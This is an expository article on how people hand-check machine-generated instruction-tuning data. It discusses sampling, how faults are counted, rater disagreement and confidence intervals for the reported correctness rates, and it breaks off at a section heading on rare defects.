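# Human checks of machine-generated instructions and demonstrations: sample size, rater agreement and reported correctness

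## What is generated and what the checker is asked

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, but that training alone does not make it good at carrying out requests. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples that each pair a request with an acceptable answer. People used to write these examples, but since about 2022 language models have written a growing share of them. The usual evidence of their quality is a hand check, in which one or a few people read a sample, often 50 to 200 examples, and report the share they judge correct.

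The most obvious reason for the change is cost. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of a machine-written example at about two cents, compared with 50 cents to a dollar for one from a human annotator. Writing examples by hand also takes imagination to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them, and Wang and colleagues noted that people tend to write tasks that researchers already study. Some data would also be sensitive or dangerous to collect, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for generating datasets.

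Generated datasets have grown much larger since then. *MedPsy* (2026) reports about 10 million generated rows for a family of small medical models. *It's All Training* (2026) trains models with up to 13 billion parameters entirely on a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### The parts of an example

A generated example has up to three parts: an instruction that describes the task, an input to which the task applies, and an output that gives the answer. One instruction in Honovich and colleagues is "Write whether the following review is positive or negative". Together with an invented input, "The soup was cold and nobody apologised", and the output "negative", it forms a complete demonstration, which a model can learn from in training or in its prompt. A different review under the same instruction makes a second demonstration.

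Some instructions need no input. "Write an essay about school safety" works by itself, although a developer could also store "write an essay about the following topic" as the instruction and "school safety" as the input. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, 35,878 of 82,439 input-output pairs have an empty input field. Because the boundary between instruction and input depends partly on how the developer stores the text, a person who must decide which of the two is at fault will sometimes find no clear answer.

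### From seeds to a dataset

Most pipelines have four stages. People write a few seed examples, a model writes new instructions in their likeness, a model supplies inputs and outputs, and a program throws out the obvious failures. Wang and colleagues set the pattern with a method they named Self-Instruct. (Their own count of four differs slightly, because they treat sorting the instructions by type as a separate step.)

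Self-Instruct began with 175 tasks written by its authors and their labmates, each with one instruction and one worked instance. To get new instructions, the program drew eight from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had GPT-3 continue them as a numbered list. New instructions that passed the filters joined the pool, so later prompts could include the model's own writing.

Each new instruction then needed an input and an output. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for tasks with only a few possible answers, it favoured one of those answers. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model identify these classification tasks and write the output first for them. In the review example, the model would start from the label "negative" and then write a review to fit it. An error in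 such a case means that the review does not match its label.

The last stage was filtering. The program kept a new instruction only if its wording was sufficiently different from every instruction already in the pool, and dropped those containing words such as "image" or "graph", which usually indicate tasks a text model cannot do. It also removed duplicate instances, identical inputs with conflicting outputs, unusually long or short instructions, and outputs that repeated the input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, at a cost of around $600. All of these rules concern form, so they would keep the soup review whether its label was "positive" or "negative".

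Honovich and colleagues needed even less human writing, 15 examples shown to the model three at a time. They had the model write instructions and inputs with some randomness, for variety, and choose the most likely word at each point when writing outputs, for accuracy.

Pipelines in 2026 keep this basic structure but add many more steps. In the system that Greco and colleagues describe, the developer fixes attributes such as topic and difficulty before the model generates examples. Programs then parse or test the output, and other language models score it. One run produced 300,000 candidate examples of database queries and kept 96,500. Developers using the system also review a small preview and revise the design before a full run. This is also a human check of a sample, but it is meant to find problems to fix and need not produce a correctness rate. Because so many candidates are filtered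 out, a correctness rate measured on them can also be far from the rate among the examples kept.

### The hand check as a measurement

Most projects check only a sample, because reading everything is rarely practical. At a minute per example, the 82,439 instances would take one reader nearly 1,400 hours, and ten million rows would take more than 80 years of full-time work. Some projects include people in the generation process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites WANLI, in which annotators filter and relabel the model's output.

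The result of a human check depends on which examples are drawn, who judges them, what counts as correct, and how the verdicts are combined into one number. Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random and one instance for each. One author served as the rater and answered yes or no on whether the instruction described a valid task, whether the input suited it, and whether the output was a correct and acceptable response. The paper gives a percentage for each question and an all-fields rate, the share of examples that passed all three, of 54%.

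Sampling an instruction first and then one of its instances gives every instruction equal weight, so an instance that shares its instruction with four others is a fifth as likely to be chosen as an instruction's only instance. The result therefore describes the 52,445 instructions better than the 82,439 instances.

Other projects divide the dataset into groups, or strata, and sample from each. *Soro* (2026), which covers a Tajik-language model trained on 40,000 synthetic examples, drew several hundred examples in proportion to the size of each subject. *DeskForge* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a desktop computer, drew its main sample of 180 instructions uniformly from 206,281. It rightly reported another 120 from selected strata separately, since pooling the two would give those strata too much weight. *TS-Skill* (2026), a set of test questions about data over time, excluded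 every example that people had already corrected, so its ratings cover only what the automatic checks had accepted.

An author who checks the output knows what the task was meant to be but has a stake in the answer. The evaluators in *TS-Skill* did not know which model had written which question, which removes one source of bias. Some checks also require specific knowledge. Anyone can judge the soup review, but *Soro* needed native speakers of Tajik. In *CARTE*, a test of models' knowledge of the French regions, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) let their two volunteers look up answers online before deciding.

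The same data can give different correctness rates under different standards. The volunteers for *CARTE* read 1,092 of 4,354 machine-written questions and called 970 correct, 79 incorrect and 43 uncertain. The published rate of 88.8% counts the uncertain ones as failures, and leaving them out gives 92.5%. *Agent-R²* (2026) generates office-work tasks for AI agents. In an audit of 100 examples, the question fully matched the intended workflow in 86 and partly matched it in 14. Counting partial matches as passes would raise the rate from 86% to 100%. A rater who always expects a direct answer would also wrongly fail some correct responses. In *It's All Training*, a fifth of the queries in the main part of the corpus call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

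Finally, somebody has to combine the verdicts from the separate checks. The *Agent-R²* audit reports 86% for the match with the workflow, 99.8% for the validity of items in the grading rubric and 97% for visual presentation. The 99.8% is a share of rubric items, two of which were wrong, so it has a different denominator from the 86%. If the presentation figure counts whole examples, the share with no fault of any kind is between 81% and 86%, depending on how often the faults occur in the same examples. The upper limit is 86% because the share of examples that pass every check cannot exceed the lowest share that passes any one check.

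Checkers also need a rule for counting faults. Honovich and colleagues assigned each incorrect example a single fault: an incomprehensible instruction, a mismatched input or a wrong output. Wang and colleagues judged each field separately. An unsuitable input that spoils the output therefore counts once under the first rule and twice under the second, so the two papers' output-error rates are not directly comparable. When more than one person rates each item, a project must also decide how to combine their verdicts. *Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (2026) had two people label each item independently and then settled on a final label. A project that accepted only items both people had passed could report a lower correctness rate from the same verdicts.

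Two sorts of error remain once these choices are made. Sampling error arises because a different 200 examples would contain a somewhat different number of bad ones. It shrinks as the sample grows, and for a small sample it hardly depends on whether the full dataset has fifty thousand examples or ten million. Rater error comes from wrong verdicts, as when a tired reader accepts "positive" for the soup review or rejects a sound answer in an unfamiliar field. Having the same person read more examples does not correct rater error. If that person accepts every fluent wrong answer, the estimated rate of correct answers becomes more precise but stays too high.

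### Validity, correctness and usefulness

"Quality" here covers at least three properties. An example is valid if the instruction makes sense and includes any material needed to carry it out. Its answer is correct if it follows the instruction for the given input. The example is useful if it improves a model's performance. Hand checks assess validity and correctness, so treating a high score as evidence of usefulness requires a further assumption.

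The soup review shows the difference between the first two. If the output is "positive", the task is valid but the answer is wrong. If the review were replaced with a list of opening hours, the task itself would be invalid, since there would be no opinion to classify. Real cases are often less clear. Wang and colleagues list an instruction to find the candidate with the highest salary, where the input was only rows of unexplained numbers and GPT-3's output was "Highest salary". They rejected both the input and the output. Another instruction asked "What is your salary?" and had a fragment of program code as its answer. They accepted the instruction and rejected only the output, although one could argue that the task was invalid because a language model has no salary to report.

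An incorrect example may still teach something. Honovich and colleagues describe a puzzle whose instruction promised a list of countries and capitals. The input contained only a clue, about a capital city on two continents, and the output was Istanbul, Turkey. They marked the example incorrect because the list was missing, while noting that the answer did fit the clue, since Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia. (Turkey's capital is in fact Ankara, a slip their discussion passes over, and a small instance of how much a verdict depends on what the rater happens to check.)

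Correct demonstrations can also make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call a demonstration in a prompt correct if its output is the one the task assigns to its input, and useful if removing it would raise the model's error rate on the questions of interest. For example, "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled "negative", is correct. They built prompts with 32 demonstrations of sentiment classification and replaced between a quarter and all of them with correctly labelled negated sentences like this one. Accuracy fell across model families and sizes, in some cases below the accuracy with no demonstrations, even though a hand check for correctness would have passed every prompt.

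Usefulness also depends on the collection as a whole. Fifty thousand copies of the soup review would have a correctness rate of 100% but no variety. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists diversity as a separate dimension. It also observes that most evaluations measure only how a model performs after using the data, without examining the data itself. Neither kind of evaluation can replace the other. An example can also be correct without following the request, as when a prompt for a sarcastic review returns a plain one with the right label. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) judges separately whether each example is well formed and correct and whether it follows the request, and admits only examples that pass both checks.

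### Where developers rely on such checks

The largest use of machine-generated instructions and demonstrations is as training data, as in *Soro*, *DeskForge* and *Agent-R²*. They are also used in prompts, where models can write their own worked examples to replace hand-made ones. However, *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit in the finished examples themselves. On competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.3% with no example and 32.6% with one it had written earlier. It scored 37.9% when it wrote a related problem and solved the test question in the same response.

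The third use is machine-written test questions. A single error does the most direct damage here, because a wrong answer key penalises models that answer correctly. *CARTE* gives some idea of how many errors can get past a first round of checking. After the volunteers' review and an automatic filter, 3,173 questions remained, including 190 that more than 90% of the 32 models tested answered wrongly. The reviewers rechecked those 190 and removed 41, typically because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible.

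## Checks of generated datasets by a single rater

Wang et al. and Honovich et al., working in parallel in late 2022, set the pattern for these checks. Each group examined 200 examples of its own generated data and found a little over half of them correct. Both published this figure along with some of the faulty examples, and argued that incorrect examples were still worth training on. Later projects have borrowed the yes-or-no questions, the approximate sample size and sometimes even the column headings.

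### The two checks of 2022

Wang and colleagues had one author rate a sample of 200 examples. The author judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks, 79% of the inputs to be appropriate, and 58% of the outputs to be correct and acceptable. All fields were valid in 54% of the examples, or 108 of the 200.

The pass rates on the three questions were 92%, 79% and 58%. The share of examples passing all three could therefore have been anywhere from 29%, if the faults overlapped as little as possible, to 58%, if they overlapped as much as possible. If the faults had been independent, it would have been about 42%. The actual share, 54%, is close to the maximum because a bad instruction or input usually came with a bad output. Only about eight of the 200 examples had an acceptable output but failed another question.

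The figure for inputs is also hard to interpret because it counts empty ones. More than two-fifths of the instances in the dataset have no input, and the rater still judged that field, accepting it where the task needed none. If the sample had the same share of empty inputs and all of them passed, only about 63% of the inputs that GPT-3 actually wrote were appropriate. The real figure was probably somewhat higher, because some empty inputs failed. The appendix includes three examples that were missing a necessary input.

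Honovich and colleagues checked whether the instruction was logical and executable, whether the input matched it, and whether the output was correct. They found 113 of 200 examples (56.5%) correct. Of the other 87, nine had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that did not match the task, and 43 had a wrong output. They write only that "we" analysed the examples. They do not name the raters, say whether there was more than one, or report any measure of agreement.

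Unnatural Instructions drew its hand-checked sample from a core set of 68,478 examples, which it later expanded to 240,670 by having a model rephrase the instructions. More than 70% of the final dataset therefore consists of rephrased versions that the hand check did not cover. Each version keeps the original input and output, including any errors in them, and gains a new error if the rewording asks for something slightly different.

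### Making the two counts comparable

Wang and colleagues report wrong outputs in 42% of their data, and Honovich and colleagues in 21.5%. The difference in counting rules can account for all of this gap, because Honovich and colleagues count only one fault per example and so leave out any wrong output that came with a bad instruction or input.

One published example shows the effect. The instruction asks which variables a scientist should control in an experiment. The input gives a hypothesis about sunlight and plant growth but describes no experiment, and the output is "A". The paper attributes the failure to the input. A rater who judged each field separately would also have rejected the output.

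Subtracting the exclusive classes in order gives cumulative rates. Removing the nine examples with bad instructions leaves 191, or 95.5%, with a valid instruction. Removing the 35 with mismatched inputs leaves 156, or 78%, with a valid instruction and input. Removing the 43 with wrong outputs leaves the 113 that are correct throughout. This calculation assumes that the raters assigned each example to the earliest field that failed. The paper does not state that rule, but its published examples are consistent with it.

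| Share of examples with | Wang and colleagues | Honovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| a valid instruction | 92% | 95.5% |
| a valid instruction and input | 71% to 79% | 78% |
| a valid instruction, input and output | 54% | 56.5% |

The middle row gives a range because Wang and colleagues reported the validity of instructions and inputs separately. The share of examples with both valid is at most 79%, the lower of the two rates, and at least 71% (92 + 79 − 100). Between 17% and 25% of their examples therefore had a wrong output despite a valid instruction and input, and the 21.5% in the other dataset falls within that range.

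The last row is the fairest comparison of the two datasets. It puts Wang and colleagues' all-fields rate 2.5 points below the other dataset's 56.5%. Comparing that 56.5% with their 58% for outputs would wrongly make their data look more accurate. Neither order means much, because 2.5 points is five examples in 200, a difference chance could easily produce, and different people applied different standards.

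### Verdicts another rater could reverse

Wang and colleagues' appendix gives some idea of how those standards worked in practice. It lists eleven examples that the rater accepted in full and nine with at least one fault. Several of these verdicts are open to dispute.

Three of the examples answer an ordinary request with program code. One instruction asks for a random password of at least six characters, and the output is a short program that would generate one. The rater accepted every field. Another asks the model to find out whether it has friends who like football or chess, and the rater rejected the instruction but accepted the code. For the question about the model's salary, the rater accepted the instruction but rejected the code. It is hard to think of a rule that would produce all three verdicts, because the questions about friends and salary seem equally valid as tasks, and it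 is not obvious why code is an acceptable answer to one but not the other.

The rater also accepted a paragraph on how to tie shoelaces, written for people who have never done it. The steps are to make a loop with one end, pass the other end through and pull it tight, then wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the loose end. Someone who followed them would not end up with a normally tied shoe, but the paragraph is fluent and looks like a set of directions, so a quick reader would tend to miss the error.

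In another case, the instruction is to write a story in which each sentence uses a word picked from a list. The rater rejected the input because the example contains no list, but accepted the story as a correct output. Without the list, nobody could check whether the story used the right words.

Honovich and colleagues published an equally debatable verdict. The task is to decide whether a statement is true or false. For the statement that Santa Claus lives at the North Pole, the model's output is "False", which they marked as incorrect. A rater who took the statement as a claim about the real world would have accepted that output.

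Each reversed verdict changes the rate for 200 examples by half a percentage point, so reversing ten disputed verdicts in the same direction would change it by five points. Readers cannot tell from the published examples how many cases were disputed, because Wang and colleagues chose those examples as illustrations. A second rater's verdicts on the same 200 examples would have given some indication. Wang and colleagues used two raters in a separate evaluation of their trained models' responses, but they reported only one person's verdicts on the data.

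### The mix of examples in the sample

A single rater's figure also depends on the kinds of examples in the sample. In *Ensemble-Instruct*, Lee, Sultan and colleagues (2023) adapted the Self-Instruct method to openly available models with at most 40 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They used separate prompts for tasks that need an input and tasks that do not. To improve accuracy, they collected three outputs for each example from different models. A program discarded the example if any two of the outputs had almost no wording in common, and otherwise took its answer from the most similar pair.

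One of the authors then rated 140 examples from one of the resulting datasets as good, bad or maybe. "Good" examples had no errors in any field and were coherent overall. "Maybe" examples had no errors but were of questionable quality, such as those with an incomplete answer.

| | Good | Bad | Maybe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 77 | 14 | 9 | 100 |
| With an input | 22 | 15 | 3 | 40 |
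| All | 99 | 29 | 12 | 140 |

The paper reports a pooled rate of 99 of 140, or 70.7%. However, it also states that each of its datasets is split almost evenly between tasks with and without an input. A simple random sample of 140 would contain about 70 of each and almost never as few as 40 with an input, so the authors presumably chose the size of each group in advance. That is a reasonable way to sample, but the pooled rate then gives the easier tasks, those without an input, a weight of 71% when they make up only about half of the data.

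The correction is to weight each group's rate by its share of the dataset. If *w* is the share of examples with an input, then

overall rate = *w* × 55% + (1 − *w*) × 77%.

An even split gives 66%, almost five points below the published figure. Counting the "maybe" examples as acceptable has an even larger effect, raising the two group rates to 62.5% and 86% and the weighted rate to about 74%.

The same formula shows how a generator can appear more accurate by producing fewer difficult tasks. When Lee and colleagues ran the original Self-Instruct method on two of their smaller models, 83.6% of the examples needed no input. If the rates had stayed at 77% for these examples and 55% for the rest, that mix would have scored about 73%, seven points more than an even split.

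### The defence of incorrect examples

Both groups in 2022 kept their data despite finding nearly half of it wrong, and they gave similar reasons. Wang and colleagues wrote that most of the faulty generations were "still in the correct format or partially correct", and so could help a model learn to follow instructions. Honovich and colleagues argued that many of the examples they had marked as incorrect "can still be considered informative", and used the puzzle answered with Istanbul as an illustration.

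This argument has some merit because GPT-3 rambled before instruction tuning, so even a wrong answer of the right type and length could teach it something about how to respond. Some of the faults are also superficial. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a question about an author's attitude to part-time work, with no text supplied. The model wrote the missing paragraph in the output field and then answered the question correctly. The example therefore contains all the necessary content, but a model trained on many like it might learn to invent material that a user forgot to supply.

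Neither paper supports this defence with a count of how many incorrect examples were partly right. "Most" and "many" are impressions from reading the examples. A category for partly correct examples, like the "maybe" in Ensemble-Instruct, would have supplied the count with almost no extra work. Both papers rely instead on the performance of models trained on the noisy data. Wang and colleagues also found that replacing the outputs with those of a stronger model improved the result, so the errors did some harm.

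In *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 52,000 examples in Japanese. They started from the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks, which they had translated and two native speakers had corrected. They sorted 100 of the new examples by hand, along with 100 from a Japanese machine translation of Alpaca, an English dataset generated with GPT-3.5. They left factual correctness out of the check because, they said, instruction data should teach a model to follow instructions, not supply it with facts.

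They sorted the examples into three classes. An example is a format violation if its supposed instruction is not actually an instruction, or if its text does not follow from the instruction. Any other example that is ungrammatical or unnatural is classed as non-fluent. The remaining examples count as high quality.

| | High quality | Non-fluent | Format violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated in Japanese | 67 | 27 | 6 |
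| Translated from English | 42 | 28 | 30 |

The 67% is therefore not a correctness rate. The rater would count a fluent Japanese answer as high quality even if it gave the wrong year for a historical event, but would reject an accurate answer with an awkward phrase. The paper's own example of non-fluent text uses a phrase meaning "a valid sequence of commands" where a Japanese speaker would prefer "appropriate instructions". Wang and colleagues' rater would probably have ignored that wording, and Sun and colleagues would have passed some of the answers that this rater rejected. The difference between 67% and 54% does not show that GPT-4's data was 13 points more accurate.

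The classes are exclusive, which again hides part of the result. An example counts as non-fluent only if it has no format violation, which leaves 94 candidates in the generated data and 70 in the translated data. Of these, 27 generated examples (29%) and 28 translated examples (40%) were non-fluent.

### Checks in 2025 and 2026

More recent checks tend to report much higher rates. *AgentSynth* (2025), which generates tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, had people assess 100 instances. The raters judged 91% of the tasks feasible and realistic, 90% coherent from step to step, and 94% relevant to the imagined user. In 88% of cases, they also agreed with the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded. *LentEx* (2026), on extracting information from text, reports that 98% of its synthetic inputs matched the intended type of text and that 91.5% of the labels were correct.

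Generators have improved a great deal since GPT-3, which probably explains much of the rise. The questions have also changed, and it is easier for a task to be realistic or a text to be on topic than for an answer to be right. Many of these papers report a rate for each question but not the share of instances that passed every question. For the four questions in *AgentSynth*, that share could be anywhere from 63% to 88%.

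Sample sizes now vary more widely. The check in *LentEx* covered 2,000 examples, ten times as many as the checks of 2022, with 20 from each domain. Equal numbers from each domain represent the whole dataset only if the domains are of similar size, for the same reason as in Ensemble-Instruct. *LentEx* reports that labels were 91% correct when the model wrote them separately from the inputs, half a point lower than when it wrote both together, and treats this as evidence for writing them together. Even in a sample this large, chance could easily produce a half-point difference, which is only ten examples.

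More usefully, some developers now use hand checks to find and repair faults. *X-Coder* (2026) generates programming problems, each with a solution and a set of tests. An audit of 150 problems found 90.0% well defined, 87.3% with a correct solution and 87.3% with correct expected results for the tests. Of the errors in the tests, 94% occurred because some problems asked for a function without specifying the form of its input and output, and their tests had blank expected results. The developers added a filter to remove such problems before they built the final training set. The audited rate for tests therefore probably understates the quality of the final data, but the audit cannot show by how much.

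In *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), one clinician audited 60 items from an early version of a medical training dataset and rejected ten (16.7%, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 9% to 28%). The clinician also flagged specific problems, most often ambiguous questions, but did not reject every flagged item. Among the exam-style questions, the clinician flagged seven as ambiguous but rejected only six in total. The developers then regenerated answers that had been cut off and dropped questions for which the answering model never reached the expected answer in eight attempts. They report that two language models screened the later version. The clinician's 16.7% rejection rate therefore describes the data before these changes.

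Before that project's final data existed, four clinicians also read trial questions and rewrote the prompts that generated them. For example, they narrowed an instruction against "outdated" treatments, because such treatments may be appropriate where resources are scarce. A correctness rate would probably not reveal this kind of problem, since each affected answer could look acceptable by itself.

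It is still common for only one person to check each part of a dataset, which can make differences between the parts hard to interpret. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) generates claims in four languages from statistical tables. One native speaker of each language labelled a sample of claims as good or bad, 317 in all. The raters judged 91% of the Chinese claims good, 88% of the Spanish and 87% of the English, but only 66% of the Hindi. Because each language had its own rater, the low figure could mean that the Hindi claims were worse or that the Hindi rater was stricter.

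The rater's comments partly explained the gap between Hindi and English. In 13% of the Hindi sample, the rater had only minor objections to the phrase "among OECD countries", which the developers later decided was acceptable. Counting those claims as good would raise the Hindi rate from 66% to about 79% and cut the gap with English from 21 points to eight. The developers could discover this only because they had asked the raters to explain each "bad" label.

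Other developers have dropped the human check. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) adapts a descendant of Self-Instruct to produce test questions and answers in English and Italian. Language models do all the scoring, on a scale from 1 to 10, and send back anything below 8 for revision. Sordo and colleagues acknowledge that using models at every stage could introduce biases that automatic measures would miss. They call targeted human evaluation crucial but leave it to future work, beginning with native speakers reading small random samples.

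## What a sample of 50, 100 or 200 can show

Wang and colleagues' rater accepted 108 of 200 examples in full. A different random 200 from the same dataset would probably have given a few more or fewer. How much the count is likely to vary depends only on the sample size and the share accepted. Calculating this variation assumes that the examples were chosen at random and that every verdict was right, so it covers only sampling error.

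### The standard error

Each example scores 1 if the rater accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the rater would accept a share *p* of the whole dataset, the expected score of a randomly drawn example is *p*. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the expected squared score is also *p*. The variance of the score is the expected squared score minus the square of the expected score, or *p* − *p*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*).

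The variances of independent draws add up, so the total score of *n* examples has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* turns it into a share and divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's share and the true rate:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If 54% of 200 examples are correct, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The error is largest when half the examples are correct and shrinks as the rate nears 0% or 100%. Because the sample size is under the square root, a developer has to read four times as many examples to halve the error.

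By the central limit theorem, the share found in a large random sample is approximately normally distributed, so about 95% of such samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for Wang and colleagues is 47.1% to 60.9%. If many people each drew their own 200 examples and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the theorem to report uncertainty in tests of language models, where the sample consists of questions rather than hand-checked examples.

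### Simple, Wilson and exact intervals

This simple interval, also known as the Wald interval, works poorly when all or nearly all examples pass. The formula estimates the standard error from the sample's share because the true rate is unknown. If all 50 examples in a sample pass, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If 49 of 50 pass, it runs from 94.1% to 101.9%.

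The simple 95% interval can also be unreliable in less obvious cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true rate. With samples of 100, it does so 95.2% of the time if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. A larger sample can also make the interval less reliable. For a defect present in 0.5% of items, the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but 79.2% with a sample of 592.

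That last drop comes from samples with exactly one defective item, which make up roughly 15% of samples of about 590. With 591 items, the simple interval for one defect reaches just above 0.5% and so contains the true rate. With 592, it stops just below 0.5%, so the intervals from all of those samples miss the true rate. Every standard method has some jumps of this kind because a count must be a whole number, but they are larger for the simple interval.

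Wilson's interval, published in 1927, avoids the weakness by working out the standard error from each candidate true rate, not from the sample. It keeps every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the limits. If *s* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96, they are

( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

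The Wilson method's limits always stay between 0% and 100%. For 49 passes out of 50, they are 89.5% and 99.6%, and for 50 out of 50 they are 92.9% and 100%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, presents the Wilson method first, partly because the simple formula can produce a negative lower limit. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson method for samples of up to 40. As a shortcut for larger samples, they suggest adding two passes and two failures to the counts and then using the simple formula, which gives nearly the same limits.

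The Clopper-Pearson exact interval avoids the normal approximation. If the true rate were at the interval's lower limit, a sample would have at least as many correct items as the one observed only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, a sample would have as few or fewer correct items only 2.5% of the time. This guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. It also makes them wider, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" unless someone needs the guarantee.

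The choice between the Wilson and exact intervals makes almost no difference for the two 2022 checks. For Wang and colleagues' 108 of 200, the Wilson interval is 47.1% to 60.8%, and the exact interval is just under 47% to just over 61%. For Honovich and colleagues' 113 of 200, the Wilson interval is 49.6% to 63.2%.

The claim that more than half of Honovich and colleagues' examples are correct is therefore borderline. To test only whether a rate exceeds some value, researchers can use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk at one end and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. In a similar example from NIST, 13% of 200 items are defective and the one-sided lower limit is 9.6%, so the sample does not show that the true rate is above 10%. For 113 of 200, the one-sided limit is 50.7%, which just supports "more than half". Researchers can defend either interval, but only if they choose it before they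 know the result.

### The dispute over small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the simple interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (CLT is the central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true accuracy rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes, from 3 questions to 100, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

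With 100 questions, simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, missing it about once in 13 times instead of the expected once in 20. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, as did Bayesian intervals calculated by first assuming that every true rate is equally likely and then updating on the results. Under that starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the Bayesian interval, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval.

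Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple method works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how large a sample it needs, while the better methods are as easy to run and do no worse on large samples. This seems right. Miller's argument relies on a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The dispute matters most for high correctness rates in samples of 50 or 100, which recent projects often report.

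These intervals also assume that the items checked were drawn at random from a larger population. Test questions rarely are, so Miller imagines an unlimited population from which they came. A generated dataset is a real population, so a developer can meet the assumption by using a random number generator to pick 200 rows. If the rater instead reads the first 200 rows, or skips the long ones, none of these intervals is reliable.

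A few projects do publish intervals. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues give a range of 9% to 28% for ten rejections among 60 medical items, which matches Wilson's formula. Platt and Nayak (2025), in *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, name the Wilson method and print a table of results from it. They used two OpenAI models to write 21,543 question-and-answer pairs about ship movements, trained a small model on them, and checked 100 of the trained model's responses by hand. The model got 75 right, with an interval of 65.7% to 82.5%. They did not report a hand check of the generated pairs.

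The intervals are most useful for the separate question types. All seven responses about unusual ship behaviour were correct, which gives an interval of 64.6% to 100% for the true rate. Eight of 13 responses about changes in speed and heading were correct, which gives an interval of 35.5% to 82.3%. Both intervals include 70%, so the true rate could be the same for both types. Platt and Nayak nevertheless write of "perfect accuracy" on the first type and explain why it should be easier than the second.

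### How many examples to read

The table gives the Wilson interval for samples in which the rater accepts exactly 50%, 90% or 98% of the examples.

| Examples read | 50% accepted | 90% accepted | 98% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.6% to 63.4% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 100 | 40.4% to 59.6% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 200 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 95.0% to 99.2% |
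| 500 | 45.6% to 54.4% | 87.1% to 92.3% | 96.4% to 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 88.0% to 91.7% | 96.9% to 98.7% |

A sample of 50 can do little more than tell a mostly good dataset from a mostly bad one. With 200 examples, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either side at a rate of 50% and about four at 90%. That is narrow enough to show that a dataset rated at 90% is much better than the ones from 2022, but too wide to show that it meets a target of 88%.

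To plan a check, a developer can turn the simple formula around. For a margin of *m* on either side, the number of examples needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If the true rate is 50%, a margin of five points requires about 384 examples and a margin of three points about 1,067. At a minute per example, the smaller sample takes between six and seven hours to read and the larger nearly 18. If the true rate is 90%, a five-point margin requires only about 138 examples. Since the rate is unknown beforehand, it is safest to plan for 50%.

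The formula does not include the size of the dataset. Each random draw has a probability *p* of being correct however large the dataset is, and the uncertainty comes from the small number of draws. The formula only needs correcting for drawing without replacement, because each example a rater reads leaves fewer unchecked. The correction multiplies the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the size of the dataset. For 200 examples from Wang and colleagues' 52,445 instructions, it reduces the margin of 6.9 points by about a hundredth of a point.

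The finite population correction matters only when the rater reads a large share of the data. The volunteers for *CARTE* read 1,092 of 4,354 questions, about a quarter. If those were chosen at random, the correction lowers the margin of error on the published 88.8% from 1.9 points to 1.6.

### Rare defects

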